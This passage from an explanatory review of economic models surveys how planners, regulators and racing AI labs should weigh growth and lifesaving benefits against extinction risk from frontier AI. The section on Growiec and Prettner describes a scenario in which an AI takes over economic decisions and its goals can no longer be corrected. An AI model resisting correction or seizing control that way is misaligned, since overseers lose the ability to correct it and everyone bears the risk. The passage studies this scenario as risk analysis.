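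The argument relies on a planner who balances consumption against safety for everyone. In an online discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

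The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper on existential risk. His objection was that consumption drives the risk in that version, when technology probably does. The 2024 draft ties the risk directly to technology, and its authors think it withstands his criticism.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let transition hazard, the danger from developing a technology, grow with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, as Jones in effect assumes, speed does not change the total transition hazard. If ζ is above 1 and the planner does not respond, faster progress increases it.

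Suppose ζ is 2 and the next stretch of technology takes ten years to develop at today's speed. In this invented example, the existing hazard of 0.1% a year adds 1% over the ten years, and developing the technology adds 4%.

| Speed | Years taken | Hazard from existing technology | Hazard from development | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 5 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Today's | 10 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
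| Half | 20 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| A quarter | 40 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| A tenth | 100 | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |

The safest speed here is half of today's. If development at today's speed added only 0.25% risk, the safest speed would be twice today's. The safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to the December 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM. The paper's abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high".

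A planner who responds to the danger can make speed less harmful. Once people have begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk from development as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β and γ are both 2. The limit is this high because of the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy, and the paper acknowledges that its formula exaggerates the effect.

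### Holding back one technology

Commentators have used the paper to argue against slowing AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post about the 2024 draft, concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". This goes further than the model, which compares faster and slower progress in all technologies together. A pause on frontier AI would leave medicine, energy and ordinary software free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines and discouraging work on engineered pathogens may do more for safety than changing the speed of all research.

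They also give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. In it, safety measures improve only with time, so the hazard t years from now is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows only as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero. People who want to slow AI so that alignment research can keep up have something like this in mind.

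*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related case for differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Several years of this might be quite valuable if transformative AI could arrive soon.

But AI might itself be the protective technology. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is small.

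Holding back AI also does not stop the rest of society from changing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short forum post, gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more coal use because demand for energy kept growing. If companies stopped improving AI today, businesses would still find new uses for existing systems, which would still spread disinformation and displace workers.

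### Jones's model with ordinary growth

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. Houlden instead assumes 2% growth whenever the AI is not running, and spreads the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly hazard, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Working through the same change under exactly log utility shows why. The planner now keeps the AI on as long as

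(g − g₀)/δ > v + g₀/ρ

where g is growth with AI, g₀ is growth without it, δ is the yearly hazard, v is the value of a year of life and ρ is the discount rate. Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI twice. It reduces what the AI adds, and it makes the future that a catastrophe would destroy more valuable. The original run of 40 years shrinks to 16 if the discount rate is 5% and to 10 if it is 2%. With γ at 2, the original run of 4.5 years disappears altogether.

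Houlden then lets the planner pause before starting the AI, with 2% growth in the meantime. Safety work during a six-month pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI later delivers 30% growth. He reports that the pause raises welfare only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The low-curvature condition is hard to reproduce. Solving the model as he describes it, with a curvature γ of 2 and the hazard falling to 0.9%, gives a gain from pausing of about 0.2% at a discount rate of either 2% or 5%.

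He also looks for the best length of pause when the hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His post originally reported that no pause was worthwhile at higher values of γ. In August 2025, he added a correction saying that an error in the code had made it miss the best answer and that the planner should pause in some cases. With γ at 2, a 2% discount rate and a hazard that falls 10% a year, the best pause is about 14 years. A pause that long can be worthwhile because incomes keep growing in the meantime.

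### Changing the baseline in Jones's gamble

Jones's build-or-leave gamble already includes 2% growth without AI, but it leaves out other dangers. The next table recalculates the risk cutoff after changing one feature of the baseline at a time, keeping growth with AI at 10% and v at 6.

| What happens without AI, or after it | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
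| A background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which AI removes | 40% | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| A background hazard of 0.2% a year, which AI removes | 43% | 13.8% | 11% |
| A background hazard of 0.1% a year, with or without AI | 35% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| No growth without AI | 45% | 12% | 7.0% |
| 4% growth without frontier AI | 27% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| AI leaves behind a new hazard of 0.1% a year | 32% | 0.02% | Never build |

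When γ is 2, a background hazard of one in a thousand nearly doubles the cutoff if AI removes the hazard, but hardly changes it if the hazard continues with or without AI. A modeller therefore has to explain how AI would make the world safer, as well as show that the world is dangerous without it.

The last row has the opposite problem, because Jones's planner faces all the danger from AI on the first day and none afterward. If a successful launch still left an extra hazard of 0.1% a year, perhaps because AI makes new weapons easier to build, a planner with γ = 2 would accept almost no risk at launch.

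In the 4% row, ordinary AI spreads through the economy while companies hold back more capable systems. The frontier system therefore adds six points of growth instead of eight, and the γ = 2 cutoff halves. Growth of 4% would be high for ordinary AI by the economists' forecasts described earlier, but industry forecasters might find it too low.

Mortality matters even more. Jones's γ = 2 cutoff rises to 29% if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, because the planner credits AI with every life saved. If ordinary medicine would have lowered the rate to 0.75% on its own, the cutoff is 18%. If medicine would have achieved the whole reduction without frontier AI, the cutoff is 4.3%, slightly below its original value. A modeller who counts cures as a benefit of AI should therefore ask which ones people or less capable systems would have found anyway.

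### How dangerous the world is without AI

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. About 10 percentage points of that come from AI and 3 from engineered pandemics, according to *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury. That leaves roughly 7% for everything except AI, including those pandemics, or 0.07% a year.

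Trammell and Aschenbrenner match their simulation to a hazard of 0.1% a year, taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. For natural disasters alone, they cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the geological record and the survival of other mammals to put the hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year.

The next table applies these figures to Jones's gamble and to the simple timing rule, where the launch risk starts at 40% and falls by 10% a year. It assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely. In the timing rule, the planner counts only humanity's survival, not the ordinary deaths that limited the wait to seven years.

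| Background hazard | Chance over a century | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 | Wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year (natural disasters, upper limit) | 0.01% | 4.9% | 105 years |
| 0.07% a year (Ord, without AI) | 7% | 8.3% | 40 years |
| 0.1% a year (Stern) | 9.5% | 9.6% | 37 years |
| 0.2% a year (twice Stern's figure) | 18% | 13.8% | 30 years |

Only the figure for natural disasters is based on a long record. Leigh compares extinction with house fires, which happen in about one home in 300 each year, often enough for insurers to price the risk accurately. Nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics, so the estimates depend on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. They may also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. Leigh notes that a century ago no one worried about nuclear weapons or bioterrorism.

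Ord's figure also fits Jones's model poorly. Leigh introduces it as the chance of extinction, but Ord includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. And an average over a century doesn't show when the danger arises. If much of the danger comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, today's hazard is lower than 0.07%, and a world that stopped all progress now would be safer than the average implies, at least for a while.

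Separating AI from the other dangers is also difficult. Leigh cites research warning that language models make specialist knowledge easier to obtain and that biological design tools make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer. If forecasters accounted for these effects when estimating pandemic risk, their estimates would be too high for a world without frontier AI. A modeller who included the full estimates in the non-AI baseline would then credit AI with removing risk that AI had helped to create.

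*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) takes the most pessimistic view of the baseline. It argues that biotechnology is becoming more dangerous, leaving less and less risk for a superintelligence to add. Even if that is right, it alone doesn't make a risky AI worth building. With a background hazard of 1% a year, Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 is 38% if the AI removes the hazard, but only 5.5% if it doesn't.

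### If someone else builds it

In all these calculations, nobody builds frontier AI if the planner decides against it. That fits a treaty covering every country able to build it, but not a single company's decision, because a rival might go ahead.

Suppose a rival will build the AI with probability q if the planner doesn't, and that the rival's system has a probability d of killing everyone. Suppose also that building first stops the rival, and that both systems bring the same benefits. The planner's cutoff becomes

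(1 − q) × c + q × d

where c is the cutoff without a rival, 4.9% when γ is 2. If the rival's risk is 10%, the cutoff is 7.4% when there is an even chance that the rival builds and 10% when the rival is certain to.

Suppose two labs each put the risk from their own AI at 8% and the risk from the other's at 10%. If each is sure the other will go ahead, both build, and each lab's decision creates the baseline risk that the other fears. A planner who could stop both labs would refuse any risk above 4.9%, so neither would build.

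The formula also assumes that building first stops the rival. If both build anyway, the first system only adds danger. When the rival is certain to build and everyone shares the benefits, the cutoff for adding a second system is zero.

National governments may care about who wins the AI race as well as whether people survive. According to Faster, Please!, Aschenbrenner regards authoritarian control after a Chinese victory as a separate existential threat. If the rival is certain to build, has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and would leave the planner's people no better off than if nobody had built AI, the cutoff rises to 14%. A government that feared its rival enough could justify almost any risk, so it needs evidence that the rival would go ahead even if domestic companies stopped. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might slow down too, in which case q depends partly on the government's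 own choice.

A small country may not realistically be able to build frontier AI or stop it. Leigh suggests that a country of Australia's size can do more by specialising in a field such as biosecurity or AI evaluation. For such a country, the baseline is a world where others build frontier AI, and the useful comparison is between that world with and without the country's safety work.

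## Modelling choices that matter more than parameter values

Adding a rival to Jones's gamble changes the formula itself, which no new value for growth or γ can do. A parameter is a number inside a model, such as 10% growth. A structural choice determines what can happen in the model: whether AI can cure diseases, whether its danger comes all at once, whether people can learn and change course, and whether one planner decides or several companies race. The distinction is blurry because leaving out a possibility often has the same effect as setting a parameter to zero, but a parameter is easier for readers to see and dispute.

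### Whether AI can save lives

Jones calculates the risk cutoff with and without a medical benefit, in which AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The last row of the table gives the cutoff from the same formula for an AI that halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
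| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Half the mortality, ordinary growth | 28% | 26% | 25% |

With γ at 2, halving the death rate alone justifies taking five times as much extinction risk from AI as raising growth to 10% alone. Even infinite consumption is worth far less than halving the death rate.

Jones's explanation is that deaths and extinction are "in the same units". The planner adds up years of life, each weighted by how good it is. Extinction removes years and a lower death rate adds them, with no ceiling on their number. Extra consumption only makes each year better, and when γ is 2 the ceiling on utility keeps that improvement small.

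The death rate is part of the effective discount rate r, so halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. One unit of welfare a year forever is then worth 66.7 units today instead of 50. Three-quarters of 66.7 is 50, so the planner would accept up to a one-in-four chance of losing everything in exchange for the lower death rate. The curvature of utility, γ, has little effect on that trade. Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the highest risk the planner would accept by more than half if AI can't affect mortality, but only from 29% to 26.5% if it can.

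Allowing AI to save lives also reverses the effect of caring more about the future. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later years much more weight. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because the added years of life also count for more.

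Many of those years belong to people who would not otherwise exist. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. The formula depends only on the difference between the birth and death rates, so raising the birth rate by half a point would also raise the γ = 2 cutoff to 29%. If the birth rate instead fell by half a point as people lived longer, the cutoff would return to 4.9%. Jones shows that the argument doesn't need permanently faster population growth. With a constant number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, although the population still doubles in that example.

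How much weight to give extra people is another structural choice. The post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The planner then accepts a 52% risk if every extra person counts fully, 36% if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it levels off faster than that. If every extra person counts fully, fast enough population growth would justify any risk, which harsimony treats as a reason to give extra people less weight.

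### Whether the danger comes all at once

Jones's gamble is over on the first day. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI that seems safe at first. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability. Transformative AI arrives (p₁) and takes over the main decisions in the economy (p₂). Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they fit at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change (p₄). An AI that people can still correct is called corrigible. The total is

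p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%, and the chance of "cornucopia", meaning explosive growth under a safe AI, is 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, takes over with 80% probability and has a 10% chance of failing in each way, p(doom) is 15% and the chance of cornucopia is 65%. A planner needs to know both probabilities, because similar values of p(doom) can come with very different chances of cornucopia.

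Growiec and Prettner then give the danger several shapes. It can be a one-time risk at the takeover, or certain extinction at a known date. It can also build up as a side effect of growth, through new weapons or pollution that an uncorrectable AI would ignore. They use two hazard functions for this case:

m = ε log C

m = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

Here m is the yearly hazard, C is consumption, and ε, m̄ and ζ are constants. In the first function the hazard rises without limit, though slowly, because consumption has to multiply for the hazard to rise by a fixed amount. In the second the hazard can't exceed m̄.

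In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and growth is 30% after a takeover and 1.75% without one. The planner then accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain, the planner accepts a takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. They conclude that the planner should never build the AI if the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption.

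These limits are much stricter than Jones's, mainly because the utility functions value life differently. Jones sets his so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead make life worth nothing at a subsistence level of consumption and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence. If the average American consumes $56,000 a year, that puts subsistence at about $1.20 a year.

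With such a low starting point, people today already have almost all the welfare the utility function allows, so growth can add very little. The next table shows the value of a year of life under this assumption, and how the one-time cutoff changes if that value is 6 instead.

| γ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth | Cutoff, as published | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
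| 0.7 | 3.2 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

No wage study supports a value of life of 432, let alone 47,000. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as extremely sensitive to risk aversion (γ). Much of that sensitivity arises because a higher γ also raises the value of life in their setup, whereas Jones resets the utility function for each γ to keep that value at 6.

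The shape of the danger matters too, as the same calculation shows for γ = 1.5:

| How the danger arrives | Limit as published | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, at the takeover | 0.28% | 16% |
| Certain extinction at a known date | At least 196 years away | At least 63 years away |
| A hazard that quickly reaches a ceiling | 0.009% a year | 0.54% a year |
| A hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | "Never" | 0.3% a year at the start, doubling in 36 years |

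(The "never" comes from the precision of the published calculation. Solving the equation directly gives a small positive limit, a hazard that starts at 0.004% a year.)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of extinction over the century after a takeover. If a modeller treats that as a one-time gamble and values a year of life at 6, the planner refuses the gamble, because 30% is above the 16% cutoff. If the modeller instead spreads the risk evenly over the century, it becomes a hazard of 0.36% a year, and the planner accepts it. The decision changes because the planner discounts future losses. At 3% a year, a loss 50 years from now has less than a quarter of the weight of a loss today. This is also why Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates a 1.2% chance that an uncorrectable AI causes extinction after 50 years, but only a 0.28% chance that it does so immediately.

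Patience therefore has opposite effects in different versions. Under log utility, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable one-time risk from 34% to 88%, because the planner cares more about centuries of fast growth. When extinction is certain at a known date, the same change makes the planner require 267 years before extinction instead of 30.

Another structural choice in this model is that very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The scenario tree includes a branch where people keep control and growth is somewhat faster than today's, but the welfare calculations compare the takeover with 1.75% growth. If AI under human control could safely deliver 5% growth, the 16% cutoff for a takeover would fall to 10%.

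Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody can stop AI. Under log utility, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of extinction at the takeover. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in seven years, so this sacrifice is equivalent to reaching each level of consumption seven years late. They conclude that people invest far too little in safety, though the calculation leaves out what removing the risk would cost.

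### Whether people can learn and change course

In most of these models, the planner decides once and learns nothing afterward. A planner who can learn may make a different choice even when the average risk is the same.

If the yearly hazard in Jones's first model is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%, the average is 1.75%, just above the 1.67% at which the planner refuses to start the AI. But if one year of use would reveal the true hazard and the planner could then switch the AI off, a planner with log utility would start it, stop after a year if the hazard is 3%, and otherwise run it for 140 years. Expected welfare would rise by almost a third. With γ at 2 it would rise by only 2%, but that is still enough to make the planner start the AI instead of refusing. To learn the true hazard within a year, the planner would need tests or near misses that distinguish 0.5% from 3%.

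Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by doing, because the information comes from developing or deploying the technology. They contrast it with learning by waiting, where people find out more as time passes even if they leave the technology as it is. Learning by doing exposes people to the danger they are trying to measure, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

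The option to wait can be very valuable in Jones's model of whether to build AI. Suppose γ is 2 and the one-time extinction risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The average risk of 5% is just above the cutoff for building, so a planner who has to decide today doesn't build. If ten years of research would reveal the true risk, the planner waits and then builds only if the AI is safe. The planner would accept an extra 1.7% risk of extinction to have this option.

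*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors. AI raises productivity in each sector that adopts it, but people may misuse it, and society learns how serious that danger is by waiting. The best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. The most surprising result is that a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology can then do more harm, so there is more reason to learn about the harm before relying on it. In Jones's models, by contrast, faster growth from AI always strengthens the case for using it.

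Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning and add a company that likes risk more than society does, because it keeps much of the gain or doesn't bear all of the harm. The company can scale the technology up at any time but can never scale it back down, and it may know more than the regulator. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. Each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose itself given what it knows, so the cap changes as it learns more.

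The proof works because a company that likes risk more than society does will stay below the speed limit only if it has learned something bad enough to worry even a risk-lover. Society would then want it to hold back too, so the regulator has no need to make it go faster. A tax could distort that choice. The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models only learning by doing, and its best rule combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. Once the passage of time also brings information, the speed limit is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that a regulator would never want to abandon partway through.

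The result does not determine how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a pause in 2023 would have been premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people learned a lot from building them.

Their model also treats harm as an ongoing loss that society survives and learns from. The economist Gans, who studies how to regulate technologies with uncertain harms, finds that making companies pay for damage after it happens works better in many cases than restricting them beforehand. This finding has the same limitation. It can't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. For catastrophes on that scale, learning helps only if it comes from something short of the catastrophe itself.

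### Whether one planner decides or several companies race

Unlike a social planner, who weighs all the costs and benefits, a company weighs its own and has to consider what its rivals will do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It uses the risk model from Gan's work on delay, with the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk at full speed. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

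A lab that slows down for a month reduces the danger but delays its own profits. Labs that chose a single binding rule to maximise their joint profits would accept another month of delay whenever it removed at least 0.25% of cumulative hazard, the monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so its threshold is 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals raises that threshold by another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore refuses any month of delay that removes less than 8.3% of cumulative hazard, 33 times the threshold under the joint rule.

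| Who decides | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with speed not affecting the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for three labs, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
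| One rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must depend on speed for them to do so. A one-year head start would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the rule behind it serves the labs' profits and leaves out their customers and everyone else who would die.

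Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which a common rule lowers to 3.8%. If loss of control means extinction, Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, and so would build the AI under the common rule but not under the race, where the risk is above that cutoff. The length of the takeoff hardly changes this comparison, but the planner needs to know who will develop the AI before deciding whether to allow it.

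A common rule for all labs lowers the risk more than restraint by one lab. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, which sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race. Even if audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, with the other 75% going to capability research, the risk would be 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would lower the risk to 4%.

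But if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan does not expect that to happen in full, because labs would delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. In the model, companies in a market above a critical size race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off, so they can't justify the race by its expected benefits to them.

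In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed research share at the outset, so none can promise to slow down only as long as the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and danger begins when the more advanced company's AI exceeds it. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves to stay at the threshold.

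A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose that racing raises a company's own profits by 20% a year, that a rival's racing lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as AI can. If both race, their profits grow 10% a year, and if both pace themselves, 5%. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever AI is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three ranges:

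| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

If the risk is below 5%, the five extra points of profit growth outweigh it, so either company would break an agreement to slow down. Above 10%, the leading company gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, which would be 1% and 2% if safety advanced at 90% of AI's top speed.

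A disaster costs the companies only their profits, so they slow down only when the danger is large. Jones's planner would accept a hazard of at most 0.8% a year for five extra points of consumption growth. So across most of the range of published forecasts, self-interested companies would race when a planner would stop. The highest forecasts are exceptions. Gan's 75% forecast implies an average hazard of 92% a year, far above the level at which companies in this example stop racing, yet the labs in Gan's model still race. Race models therefore differ in structure, and much depends on whether companies can see a rival speed up and respond in time.

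Fudenberg and Koh test this by letting companies hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that period is short enough. If it is longer, a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. At higher levels of danger, pacing survives any delay.

### How to choose between structures

Evidence can settle some questions about what a model should include, which limits a modeller's freedom to get any answer by choosing the structure. It can settle these questions better than it can settle the value of γ, because nobody can observe how people value money at 55 times today's income. Researchers can observe how long companies use new models internally before releasing them, which is the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They can also check whether a company speeds up after a rival's release, and whether a model that accepted correction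 still accepts it after further training. They will be able to use death rates to find out whether medicine based on AI saves lives, though separating its effect from that of ordinary medicine will take work.

Climate economics has had a similar problem for decades, and its modellers deal with it by running different models on the same inputs. After Stern's 2007 review called for much faster emissions cuts than most economists did, William Nordhaus put Stern's low discount rate into his own model and got a similar result. Most of their disagreement was about how much future people should count rather than about the climate. Kenneth Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues later compared six climate models and found that uncertainty about inputs such as productivity growth generally mattered more than the differences between the models.

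That finding may not apply to AI models. The climate models all included emissions, temperature and output, so the researchers could give them the same inputs. Some AI models can also share inputs. For example, using Jones's value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the planner's cutoff from 0.28% to 16%. But Jones's model has no variable for how long a company keeps a new system hidden, and Gan's has none for the lives that AI might save.

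## Carrying uncertainty through to the recommendation

Even an analyst who uses only one model has to turn uncertain inputs into a single recommendation. In his paper on safety spending, Jones tries two ways of doing this, first varying the inputs one at a time and then all at once, and the two exercises give quite different impressions.

### One input at a time

When Jones varies one parameter at a time, the planner still spends 5.9% of GDP a year on safety if the removable share of the risk (φ) falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and 7.2% if the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove (ξ) falls from 0.5 to 0.2 instead. But solving the planner's spending rule with both changes gives zero, which a reader couldn't infer from either result.

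One-at-a-time methods miss joint effects, even in something as simple as price times quantity. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, call this the crucial limitation of such methods. The methods are still the usual choice in the field they reviewed, real options, which values the flexibility to delay or abandon an investment. Fewer than 1% of the field's publications mention a method that varies all the inputs together.

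The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If each input is one dimension of a box, changing one input at a time only tests points on lines through the centre, all of which lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With ten inputs the ball fills 0.25% of the box, which is why Saltelli (2016) says the method leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. With five inputs, the number Jones later varies together, the ball would fill 16%.

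### Ten million draws

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every input at random, solves the model, and repeats. Jones does this ten million times with flat distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove (φ) | 0–100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0–99% |
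| Value of a remaining life | $5 million–$15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 5–20 |

The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1% across the draws. It is zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% in 65.1%, so in the model it is nearly always best to spend either nothing or a great deal. Among the draws with any spending, the average is about 12%.

Jones also runs a variant that gives some weight to a future population as large as today's, which raises the average to 18.4% and cuts the share of draws at zero to 15.0%. Another variant lets the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, which raises the average to 20.7%, with 12.8% of draws at zero.

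He keeps γ, the curvature of utility, at 2 throughout. This matters little here, since the best share at the baseline is 18.0% with a γ of 1, 15.8% with 2 and 14.2% with 3. But raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the cutoff in his build-or-leave gamble from 36% to 1.9%, so a simulation of that model would have to vary γ.

### Which inputs cause the spread

Jones reports how widely the answers vary, but not which inputs cause the variation. By Kozlova and Yeomans's definition, a simulation that doesn't identify those inputs is not strictly a global sensitivity analysis.

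Comparing the draws that give different advice can show what drives the difference. With the danger ten years away, the planner spends nothing in about 77% of draws when ξ is 0.1, 24% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.9. So ineffective safety work, represented by a low ξ, explains many of the draws with no spending.

Variance-based analysis uses Sobol' indices to divide the variance of the output among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned its true value. Its total index also includes the variance it causes jointly with other inputs.

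Calculating them for the best share would take another simulation, but they can be worked out by hand for what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. That sum is δ₀ × φ × the value of life. For a flat distribution starting at zero, the variance is one-third of the squared mean, and for Jones's value of life it is one-twelfth. The variance of the product, relative to its own squared mean, is therefore

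(1 + 1/3) × (1 + 1/3) × (1 + 1/12) − 1 = 0.926

Dividing each input's own variance by 0.926 gives its first-order index.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 36% | 52% |
| Removable share | 36% | 52% |
| Value of life | 9% | 16% |

The first-order indices add up to 81%. The other 19% arises only when inputs change together, and a one-at-a-time analysis would miss it.

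Climate economists have used this method on DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. In *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014) found significant interactions between inputs, and found that experts asked to judge which inputs mattered had misclassified some of the important ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a related method to nine attack scenarios with four risk factors each. No single factor explains the spread in total risk, so better data on one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

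### Why the average is not the advice

The 8.1% figure averages policies chosen by planners who each know their draw's inputs exactly, so it isn't the amount to spend when the inputs are uncertain. *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) makes this point about climate models, where the policymaker inside the model doesn't share the modeller's uncertainty about which values to enter. Averaging the policies amounts to assuming that policymakers will learn the true values just before they have to act.

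Suppose the extinction risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, with Jones's other inputs at their baselines. A planner who knew the true risk would spend nothing if it were 0.1% and 22.6% of GDP if it were 1.9%, an average of 11.3%. A planner who doesn't know should spend 15.8%, the same as if the risk were known to be 1%, because the expected benefit of spending depends only on the average risk.

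The same reasoning gives a single best spending share across all of Jones's uncertain inputs. If the danger is fixed at ten years away, the risk, the removable share and the value of life each multiply the benefit of spending, so only their averages matter, provided they are independent. With those averages, eliminating the removable risk is worth 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 0.61 of a year's GDP.

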